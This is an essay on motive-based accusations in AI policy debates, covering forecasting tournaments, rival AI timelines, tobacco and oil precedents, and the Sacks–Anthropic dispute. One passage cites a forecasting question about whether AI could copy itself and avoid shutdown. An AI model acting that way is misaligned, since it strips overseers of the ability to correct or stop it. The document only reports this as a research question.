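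Davis considers a bare accusation of bad faith irrelevant in an object-level argument and too vague in an argument about motives. "You oppose this bill because your company would have to pay for the audits" is a much better accusation than "you are arguing in bad faith", because the accused can answer it by showing that the company already pays for audits, or that they opposed similar bills before they had a company. Someone accused only of bad faith can do little except insist that they are sincere, and Davis finds it implausible when people claim to have no agenda.

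His advice works best for people trying to find out whether something is true. It is less useful to legislators deciding whether to rely on a company's promise, because a promise contains no argument to examine.

### Conflicts disguised as disagreements

Davis uses an invented dispute to illustrate what an argument about motives could achieve. A factory owner wants to expand onto neighbouring wetlands, and the head of a local environmental group wants to stop him. The commission that can block the expansion has a mandate to protect birds but not wetlands. The factory emits small amounts of a gas called Examplene. The environmentalist therefore tells the commission that, according to the latest science, Examplene makes birds sad. The owner replies that according to even later science it makes them happy, and that the earlier researchers mistook the birds' laughter for tears.

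Neither of them much cares how the gas affects birds' moods. They want different things done with the wetlands, and they argue about birds because the commission won't consider anything else. Davis calls this a conflict disguised as a disagreement. One of them will have to lose the fight over the wetlands, but the public doesn't also have to end up with a false belief about Examplene. He thinks society has a better chance of learning the truth if someone is allowed to point out both parties' biases. For example, if the owner went through twenty studies and presented only the three that suited him, those three are much weaker evidence than they look.

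The same thing could happen with an AI bill. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make every developer of large models pay for an outside safety audit before releasing a model. The committee in charge deals only with public health, so it will act only on evidence that the models could help people make biological weapons. A campaigner wants the bill mainly because audits would slow a race that she thinks could end in human extinction. The founder of a small AI company opposes it mainly because he can't afford the audits. At the hearing, she cites experiments in which chatbots helped novices plan dangerous laboratory work, and he cites experiments in which novices did just as well with a search engine.

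A legislator could find out whether this is a real disagreement by asking each witness whether they would switch sides if the other's experiments proved correct. Neither would, because the campaigner would still want to slow the race and the founder still couldn't pay for audits. If they admitted this to each other, they might find a bargain, such as having the state pay for audits of small companies. The founder could then stay in business, and the campaigner would get her audits. Health officials who later need to know what chatbots can teach a novice would also have a more accurate record.

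But the witnesses have a good reason not to admit it. Under the committee's rules, the first to concede the point about biology loses the vote. The owner and the environmentalist are in the same position before their commission. Private talks might help, or the legislature could give the committee a wider remit, but advice to be open about motives won't do much by itself while the rules reward people for hiding them.

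Not every dispute about a bill has this form. If the founder opposed the audits because he thought auditors could not detect dangerous capabilities, evidence that they could might change his mind. The two founders would sound much the same at the hearing. Asking them what would change their position helps tell them apart, if they answer honestly.

### Objections from Davis's readers

Some of the best criticism of *Assume Bad Faith* came from later reviews on the forum LessWrong. One reviewer thought Davis had overlooked what the advice to assume good faith is for. People in a conflict tend to exaggerate each other's mistakes and slide into "escalation spirals of distrust", and the advice helps them stop. They only need to remember that they may have misread the other person or guessed the wrong agenda, which doesn't require believing anything false about that person. Another reviewer added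 that assuming good faith stops people from using an opponent's supposed motives to excuse their own.

This objection shows that Davis's two strategies are incomplete. Someone who answers only the claims still has to decide what the claims are, and an angry reader tends to find the worst meaning. A reader who follows Davis's advice stays just as suspicious and only keeps the suspicion out of the reply. A third reviewer took Davis's side, asking why people shouldn't believe the truth about each other's self-deception and still behave considerately. Some people can presumably do that, though it is hard in the middle of a quarrel.

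Another reviewer complained that Davis changes the meaning of "bad faith." He first observes that most people use the term wrongly, but when he discusses what those people think about bad faith, he substitutes his own definition. For example, he says the belief that bad faith is unusual gives people a warped view of the world. If "bad faith" means having any hidden motive, it isn't clear that people believe this. If it means what people have in mind when they walk out of a conversation, Davis never describes that meaning.

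The complaint is correct, and it weakens the argument for the post's title more than the argument for its advice. Hidden motives are common, but that doesn't show that deliberate deceit is, and deceit is what most people resent being accused of. Still, as a defender of the post replied, people who want to accuse someone of bad faith, under either definition, would usually do better to say something more specific.

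### Aumann's theorem

Davis's argument depends heavily on the premise that sincere disagreements about facts rarely last. He returned to this premise in January 2026 in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, where he based it on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. The theorem is about ideal reasoners called Bayesians, who start with a probability, called a prior, and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, states that rational Bayesians must have the same estimate if they have identical priors and if their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

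For example, Ines and Paul both start with a 50% probability that an AI model has a dangerous flaw. Each privately runs a test that comes back positive 80% of the time if the flaw is there and 20% of the time if it isn't. Ines's test is positive, so she moves to 80%, while Paul's is negative, so he moves to 20%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, and both return to 50%. Neither can reasonably stick to their own number, because the other's is equally good evidence.

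Suppose that Paul had started at 1%. After his negative test he is at about 0.25%. If he and Ines know each other's starting points, they can again work out both results, which cancel out, so Ines goes back to 50% and Paul to 1%. They have been honest, reasoned perfectly and shared all their evidence, and they still disagree. More tests could bring their estimates closer. After four more positive results, Ines would be above 99% and Paul at about 72%. But nobody can run repeated tests of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

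Forecasts about AI risk fail the theorem's conditions in several ways. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic even in general, and the right prior is especially hard to identify for a danger without precedent. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance and much less from randomness. It gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three more. Depending on the question, 1/6 and 4/6 are both reasonable answers. Two sincere people can start with estimates that differ as much when they assess the same unfamiliar technology.

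Common knowledge is also missing. Company researchers have seen results that outsiders haven't, many published estimates are rough guesses, and people in each camp doubt that people in the other reason well. That doubt alone prevents the theorem from applying. A reader of Davis's later post added that the theorem describes where ideal reasoners must end up but gives no practical way to get there. The reader thought the one attempt he knew of to show otherwise required an impossible amount of thinking.

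Davis could correctly reply that Paul has no right to favour his 1% merely because it is his, and if Paul can't say why he started there, his confidence looks like a bias. But people's starting points on AI usually rest on long experience of which kinds of predictions come true and which arguments fail. That experience is evidence of a sort, but it is very hard to share in a conversation, whereas the friend who checked the concert website could pass on everything relevant in one sentence.

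### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, mostly failed to persuade each other about AI risk. Some observers blamed a lack of engagement, or thought that the superforecasters had not taken in the best arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up designed to test these explanations by having people who disagreed about AI risk argue at length.

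The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mainly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, debated on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

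The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median answers hardly changed, as the first two rows show.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
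| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
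| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned participants' forecasts fell only slightly, and the sceptics had little to do with it. Six of the participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments that side had given for itself. For example, concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing every last person would be extremely hard, and sceptics knew that concerned participants thought competition would make AI companies careless. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and people can summarise an argument without fully appreciating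 why others find it convincing.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for what did divide the groups, and found that events before 2030 accounted for little of it. One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Views about the long term mattered much more. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century, and they gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that it would do severe harm within the next thousand years. But the concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the whole period.

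These forecasts rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare similarly badly alongside a more intelligent newcomer. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see real systems do something dangerous. These are differences in priors, and Aumann's theorem applies only to people who share the same priors.

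The study is good evidence that people can argue for weeks, understand each other and still disagree without anyone lying. The participants had little to gain from deceit, since they appear in the report under pseudonyms, the institute paid them for their time, and the researchers chose them partly for being collaborative. The study is much weaker evidence that they were unbiased. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement came from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to truth. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is probably because people trust their peers' reasoning, but loyalty to those peers would produce the same result.

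The sample was also small and unusual. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and is a major funder of AI safety work, recommended some of the concerned participants, and the researchers picked both groups because they disagreed strongly. But convergence is slow in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with academic opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many better understood when it held.

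### Two camps after a year of argument

The dispute between two well-known groups of AI forecasters has lasted longer and happened in public. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more in a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained why it was hard to find a middle ground, noting in a heading that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another. They also praised Kokotajlo for conceding in a podcast that his 2021 predictions about AI's social effects had mostly been wrong about the direction of change, although those about the technology had been "eerily accurate".

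The joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025 made the disagreement much more precise. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They disagreed about whether it would arrive that soon. Kokotajlo's group thought it probably would, and that progress would speed up greatly once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers could build strong AGI only through slow feedback from use in the real world.

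The two groups also read the same evidence differently. Both expected AI systems to beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years. Kokotajlo's group took high scores on some of those tests as important signs that AI research would soon be automated. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the tests were a poor measure of real work, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

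In his 2026 post, Davis warns about friendly agreements of this kind. He imagines a set of objects that are all grey. Jade wrongly sees 20% of them as green, and Ruby wrongly sees 20% of them as red. If each tries to cooperate by accepting the other's view whenever the other cares about it, they will agree that 20% of the objects are green and 20% are red. They will be happier but further from the truth. To get the right answer, Jade has to reject Ruby's claim that some of the objects are red.

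The joint essay doesn't seem like this sort of trade, since its authors kept stating where they differed. But their agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. They all expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics, some without human help. If mathematics counts as science, the shared forecast failed more than two years before that date.

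On 10 November 2026 both groups published their positions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of such a large effect by that date. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

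Kapoor and colleagues also expected AI to keep improving quickly and took the automation of AI research seriously. But they saw "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues wanted better institutions and more resilience to harm, and said their "worldview and priors" shaped their research. After more than a year of debates, a workshop and a joint essay, the camps were still far apart on what would happen next and what to do about it.

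Kokotajlo's group has at least changed its mind in both directions. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By the time of the joint essay, these had moved later, to 2030 and 2035. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its forecasts for automated programming closer again, and in November its expectations jumped forward. Davis says an honest Bayesian's beliefs should move unpredictably as evidence arrives, and the group's forecasts did. Someone who wanted only to keep the public alarmed would have little reason to announce the later dates.

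None of this refutes Davis's premise as he states it. In his 2026 post he calls a disagreement dishonest if at least one party behaves as if they had some goal other than the truth, and he says "mere" bias is enough. A person who has spent years warning about AI, or has built a reputation on predicting gradual change, may well be biased in ways nobody can see. But different priors would produce the same long disagreement, so we can't tell from its length which explanation is right. If Davis's premise is true only in this weak sense, a critic can't use it to conclude that a particular opponent is lying.

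The forecasters are also weak evidence of how often lasting disagreements are sincere. They volunteered to debate people who disagreed with them and to put numbers on their views, which a lobbyist at a hearing has little reason to do. They also said what would count against their views. In a passage that the joint essay quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI succeeds in improving itself. Lifland and colleagues have forecast a development for 2027 that outsiders should be able to recognise if it happens.

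## The case for suspecting interests first

Outsiders can check much less when a company announces the results of its own private tests than when forecasters publish their probabilities and debate opponents for weeks. When money or power depends on a claim that is hard to check, some people think the audience should first ask who gains from it. The audience can ask this without assuming that the speaker is lying, because honest people with a stake also choose which facts to mention and when to speak, and their stake is evidence about how they chose.

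### What a speaker leaves out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AI model passes a certain test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 40%. A reader initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If an independent laboratory runs the test once and reports a pass, the reader should become about 69% confident that the model is safe, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) is about 0.69.

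Now suppose the developer runs five separate tests and announces only one pass, if it gets any. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least one. A dangerous model will fail all five only about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power), so the developer will have a pass to announce the other 92%. A reader who knows how the developer chose the result should be only about 52% confident that the model is safe. The reader has learned almost nothing, even though the announcement is true and the developer may sincerely believe in the model.

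The reader's confidence drops back towards its starting point of 50% but not below it, so the developer's interest is no reason to believe the opposite. If the developer honestly publishes all five results, four passes and a failure, the reader should be about 81% confident, whoever ran the tests.

Outsiders rarely know how many tests there were, so the developer's stake may be their best clue to selective reporting. They can consider that stake and still presume good faith, since a sincere speaker can mislead them this way as easily as a liar can.

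Medical journals offer some evidence that interests and opinions go together. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* compares opinion pieces about a drug that helps people stop smoking. Where the authors had conflicts of interest or a drug company had funded the article, 67 of 80 pieces took a positive view of the drug's role, compared with 55 of the other 141. The odds of a positive view were about eight times higher in the first group, and more than ten times higher when the researchers left out articles that disclosed nothing either way. Companies may have funded doctors who already liked the drug, and the figures can't show which group was right. But a reader who saw only the pieces by interested authors would have had a very lopsided picture of medical opinion.

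### What tobacco and oil companies knew

The classic precedent for suspecting interests first is the tobacco industry. By 1950, medical researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954. Hill had convinced them that funding science was better than shunning it. They planned to create a controversy by giving money to scientists and amplifying those who doubted the link between smoking and disease. This could work even if the scientists were sincere, because a company could look for honest doubters and pay for their research.

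For about forty years, outsiders could prove little about what tobacco companies intended. In 1994 someone leaked a few thousand secret documents, and in 1998 the companies released millions more under a settlement with 46 US states. Smith and McDaniel (2016) report in *The Policy Dystopia Model* that researchers found in these documents that the industry had paid scientists, developed studies and even created its own journals to spread doubt about the dangers of tobacco. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a major British company showed that tobacco firms knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing didn't work, but promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Legislators have reason to remember this when an AI company offers voluntary testing in place of a law.

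The oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, also knew more than it admitted. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's internal forecasts with later temperatures and found most of them accurate. By the 1980s the company knew how much warming its products were likely to cause. In PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran says that Exxon's public statements exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models. *The science of spin* calls such conduct "manufactured doubt" and gives further examples from makers of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT.

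The best historical argument for looking at interests first is the tobacco industry. The companies' interest was obvious from the start, but anyone who waited for proof of deceit before suspecting them would have waited until the 1990s. However, cases like this are famous because the suspicion turned out to be right, and few people write histories of companies whose reassurances were true. They therefore show that firms with a dangerous and profitable product sometimes deceive the public for decades, but not how often this happens.

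In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that people could use scepticism about superintelligence in the same way. He called scepticism "politicized" when someone voices it for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. He found only hints of politicized scepticism at the time and thought that much of the existing scepticism was honest, but he expected the tactic to be very effective if companies took it up. The people who understood AI best were also building it, as if tobacco agronomists had also been the ones studying cancer. Many computer scientists were already sceptical, because grand predictions had failed before and the field had lost funding as a result. Nobody could settle the question by experiment in advance, and some of the companies owned the platforms where people got their news.

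Baum worried that dishonest campaigners would use honest sceptics, so he suggested that sceptics turn down some speaking invitations. He also saw that a company might profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation.

### Four different charges

People who point to an opponent's interests may be accusing them of lying, deceiving themselves, having a conflict of interest, or being useful to somebody else. They often fail to distinguish these charges, although each needs different evidence.

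Lying is the only one of the four charges that alleges bad faith in the strict sense, because a liar asserts what they don't believe. The accuser needs evidence of what the speaker really thought, which Exxon's internal forecasts supplied. In 2025, Amodei accused Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

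A self-deceived person believes what they say, but only because it suits them. An example might be an executive whose company paid for reassuring research and who came to believe it. Asking whether such a person is sincere won't reveal the self-deception, so an accuser has to show a pattern, for instance that the person accepts weak arguments for the convenient conclusion but demands proof of the inconvenient one.

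A person can have a conflict of interest whether or not it affects their judgment. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, Law (1993) reviewed a book by P. N. Lee, who had long argued that passive smoking was not a hazard. Law called it misleading that the book did not reveal Lee's consultancy to the tobacco industry. The usual remedy is disclosure. In the Platformer column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which is largely about an Anthropic model, the columnist begins by telling readers that his fiancé works at the company.

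People can serve an interest they don't share. In June 1986 *The Times* ran a story headlined "passive smoking: no significant danger", about a study it said had involved over 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer, too few either to show an effect or to rule out a substantial risk. An industry-funded council quickly exploited the story. The newspaper had helped the tobacco companies, but that alone isn't evidence that its journalists meant to.

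### Baptists and bootleggers

Amodei and Altman have said that their product could be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies said theirs was safe, so people who distrust the AI warnings need a different precedent. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) finds one in the American prohibition of alcohol, using economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The Baptists sincerely thought that alcohol was ruining society, while the bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists are people who believe in the danger ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and freely shared software.

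He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks. Congress passed a law in 2010, but by his account those banks became much larger. The example is a good reason to ask who would gain from a particular AI law, but it isn't evidence of what any AI executive intends.

Andreessen adds that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and he also argues that AI cannot want to kill anybody because it isn't alive. But he soon questions the Baptists' motives too. He suggests that some who build AI advertise its dangers to make their work sound important, that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that parts of the movement resemble a cult. If these people would pass a polygraph test, they can't all be lying, so at most he is alleging self-deception and conflicts of interest. To show that salaries explain the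 fear, he would need to show that researchers became worried after they started being paid, not before.

The writer Alan Jacobs annotated Andreessen's essay and followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence of people "paid to attack AI". It led to work by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits as well as causes for concern. Jacobs called the description "a plain old lie", but carelessness would also explain it, and Jacobs offers no evidence that Andreessen knew it was false. Disconnect questioned Andreessen's own interests, noting that his investment firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before he took up AI.

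### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the bootlegger charge against Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company or group shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had supported state regulation, and was the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a California law requiring more openness from the leading developers, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

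Anthropic replied a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). In it, the company's head pointed out that SB 53 exempts firms with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He preferred a single national standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, and that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

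The exemption is the best of these answers because anyone can check it in the law. A rule that doesn't apply to start-ups can't burden them with paperwork, although a later legislature could lower the threshold. The point about customers is weaker, because a company may be glad to sell to start-ups that build on its model and still prefer that none of them build a rival. Refusing Chinese customers suggests that Anthropic sometimes puts other things before revenue, but it has little to do with SB 53.

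Other people's motives soon came up too. Reid Hoffman, a partner at a firm that had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys", and Sacks responded by attacking him for funding campaigns against President Trump. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes Amodei's statement as "clearly designed to calm investors". That may be right, but the statement's purpose doesn't affect whether the exemption exists.

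Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was by then running at $65 billion a year, more than nine times the figure in Amodei's earlier statement, so the company had much more to gain from favourable rules. Amodei answered that it tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller competitors. Sacks also objected that a regulator would make models queue for approval, like drivers at a licensing office, and would handicap the United States against China. Readers can assess that objection without a theory of Amodei's motives. Kahn replied with the example of San Francisco's restaurants, which face plenty of regulation. Big chains probably cope with it more easily, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

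Internal messages showing that Anthropic's executives wanted rules to shut out rivals would strongly support Sacks's claim, as the tobacco documents supported that industry's critics. A long record of backing exemptions for small firms and rules that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be evidence against it.

Regulatory capture can also coexist with a real danger, and officials who look only for capture may miss the danger. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. According to Platformer, the administration changed course in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at exploiting software flaws that officials saw a threat to national security. They began discussing government reviews of new models before release. Anthropic had as much to gain from regulation as before,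 but officials changed their minds because of what the model could do.

### Extinction as hype or distraction

Scholars of present-day harms also suspect that companies gain from talk of catastrophe, though they want more regulation and Andreessen and Sacks want less. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause cited a paper on the risks of language models, often called "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's useful proposals. They wrote that the letter ignored exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power, and exaggerated what the systems could do. They also alleged a conflict of interest, describing academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", but gave no figures.

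In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called corporate talk of extinction a "maneuver" that misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. As evidence they pointed to the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023, and to OpenAI's claims about GPT-4, which nobody outside the company could test because it wouldn't describe its training data. Bender says in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

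Secrecy about training data is a real reason for doubt, just as it is when someone announces a passed test without saying how many tests were run. But it can't show that executives disbelieve their own warnings. The hype charge also depends on the technology being much weaker than its makers say. Bender and Hanna denied that language models could reason at all, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems are solving open problems in mathematics.

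*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes a more careful version of this argument. It takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to worry about, because their profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Loi and colleagues add that funding safety research lets companies look responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms. They also point to the money behind this research, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy, and to a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed someone with a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI.

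This argument works only as long as governments don't act on the warnings. In 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, mainly because officials were worried about hacking. A government that expected extinction would presumably restrict sales much more. Evidence that attention to present harms did not fall as talk of extinction spread would also count against the idea that such talk distracts from those harms.

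Critics who call AI risk a distraction often object to whom the talk benefits, without making any claim about what anybody believes. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, said that the pause letter asserted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind the letter. Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI. System Malfunction's *A discussion with Alex Hanna* quotes Bender as observing that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to kill everyone agree that it will be immensely powerful. On that view, even a sincere campaigner is advertising the product. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) extend the charge to people who defend some responsible uses of AI. They argue that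 such people are "carrying water" for bad companies, but say they are not criticising users' personal ethics.

But almost any statement is useful to somebody. If Baum was right, a company that wants no safety rules for its most advanced models could benefit from a linguist who says the danger is imaginary. That benefit would not be evidence that she is insincere, and the same reasoning applies to the people she criticises.

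### The plea to stigmatise company staff

Some of the harshest charges against AI companies come from people who think the warnings are true. In 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who posts on the forum LessWrong as geoffreymiller, urged fellow AI safety advocates to stigmatise the people who lead, fund and work for companies trying to build superintelligence. He included many of those companies' safety researchers, but he was not calling for violence. He argued that advocates who call the industry reckless but won't condemn anyone in it look as if they don't believe what they say. He also thought disgrace could take away the prestige of such jobs faster than any law or treaty.

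Miller thinks money has corrupted people at leading AI companies. He says OpenAI and then Anthropic won the support of safety advocates and later broke most of their safety commitments. He cites the billions that Altman and Amodei are each said to be worth, and argues that with so much to gain, corruption takes only "a bit of rationalization and self-deception". But the fortunes show only a conflict of interest, since someone who sincerely believed that careful companies should lead the field would own the same shares. Broken commitments are better evidence if the company could have kept them but dropped them when they became expensive. Miller's claim would be weaker if staff held the same views before they were paid for them, or kept arguing for safety measures that cost them money.

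A researcher working on alignment at OpenAI replied that he was there because he took the risk seriously. This is a good answer to a charge of lying but a weaker one to a charge of self-deception, because a self-deceived person would sincerely say the same.

Miller's argument hardly depends on this charge, though, since building superintelligence would be just as dangerous if the builders' motives were pure. If he is right that the staff have deceived themselves, then they believe what they say and are, in the strict sense, acting in good faith.

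His remark about advocates who seem not to believe their own warnings resembles Andreessen's advice to "watch their actions, not their words" when people both build AI and fear it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, another AI safety advocate, reports that politicians reacted similarly to a safety bill, which they took for an attempt at regulatory capture. Soares thought their reaction made sense, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for something as modest as annual reports. The inference is reasonable when people are free to act on their beliefs. But sponsors of a bill have to ask for something that can pass, and an engineer may stay at a company because she expects a more careless person to replace her. A mismatch between words and actions is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but it is weak evidence of insincerity until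 the person has had a chance to explain.

### When everyone has an interest

Everyone in these disputes gains something from being believed, so every side can dismiss the others by citing their motives instead of answering their arguments. C. S. Lewis called this Bulverism and pointed out that all sides can do it in any argument. If having an interest is enough to discredit a speaker, then applying that test evenly discredits every side and leaves the public with nobody to listen to.

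An interest shouldn't reduce the weight of every claim equally. A developer with many unpublished tests can select evidence far more freely than a campaigner who argues from public documents, because the campaigner's opponents can point out what she leaves out. Agreement between people with opposed interests also deserves more weight than either side's word alone. If Anthropic and an investor who opposes regulation both reported that a model could break into banks, neither one's interest would explain both reports.

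People seldom apply suspicion evenly. Andreessen treats a researcher's grant as payment for spreading panic, but doesn't treat his own firm's investments as a reason to doubt his optimism. Critics can guard against this by asking whether they would accept the same argument about someone on their own side. They should also be wary of counting status, ideology and friendship as interests, because everyone has those.

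Suspecting everyone equally can still favour one side. Doubt about whether cigarettes were safe was enough to delay regulation, so the tobacco companies didn't need to convince the public that they were. Similarly, if legislators discount everybody who talks about AI and then do nothing, those who wanted no rules get what they wanted. Legislators who trust nobody would do better to make developers publish all their safety tests, including the failures, and let outsiders rerun them.

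## The case for good faith that can be withdrawn

People who argue about AI often face the same opponents for years and can learn from their opponents' behavior. They can therefore start by trusting an opponent, withdraw that trust on evidence of deceit, and leave the opponent a way to regain it. How much evidence they should require depends on how harmful it would be to trust a deceitful opponent or distrust an honest one. Game theorists have studied such rules for decades using the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

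### Tit for tat

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In an argument, cooperating could mean answering what the other person actually claimed, and defecting could mean distorting it. These are the usual payoffs to a player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Cooperation makes sense only if the players expect to meet again and can respond to each other's past moves.

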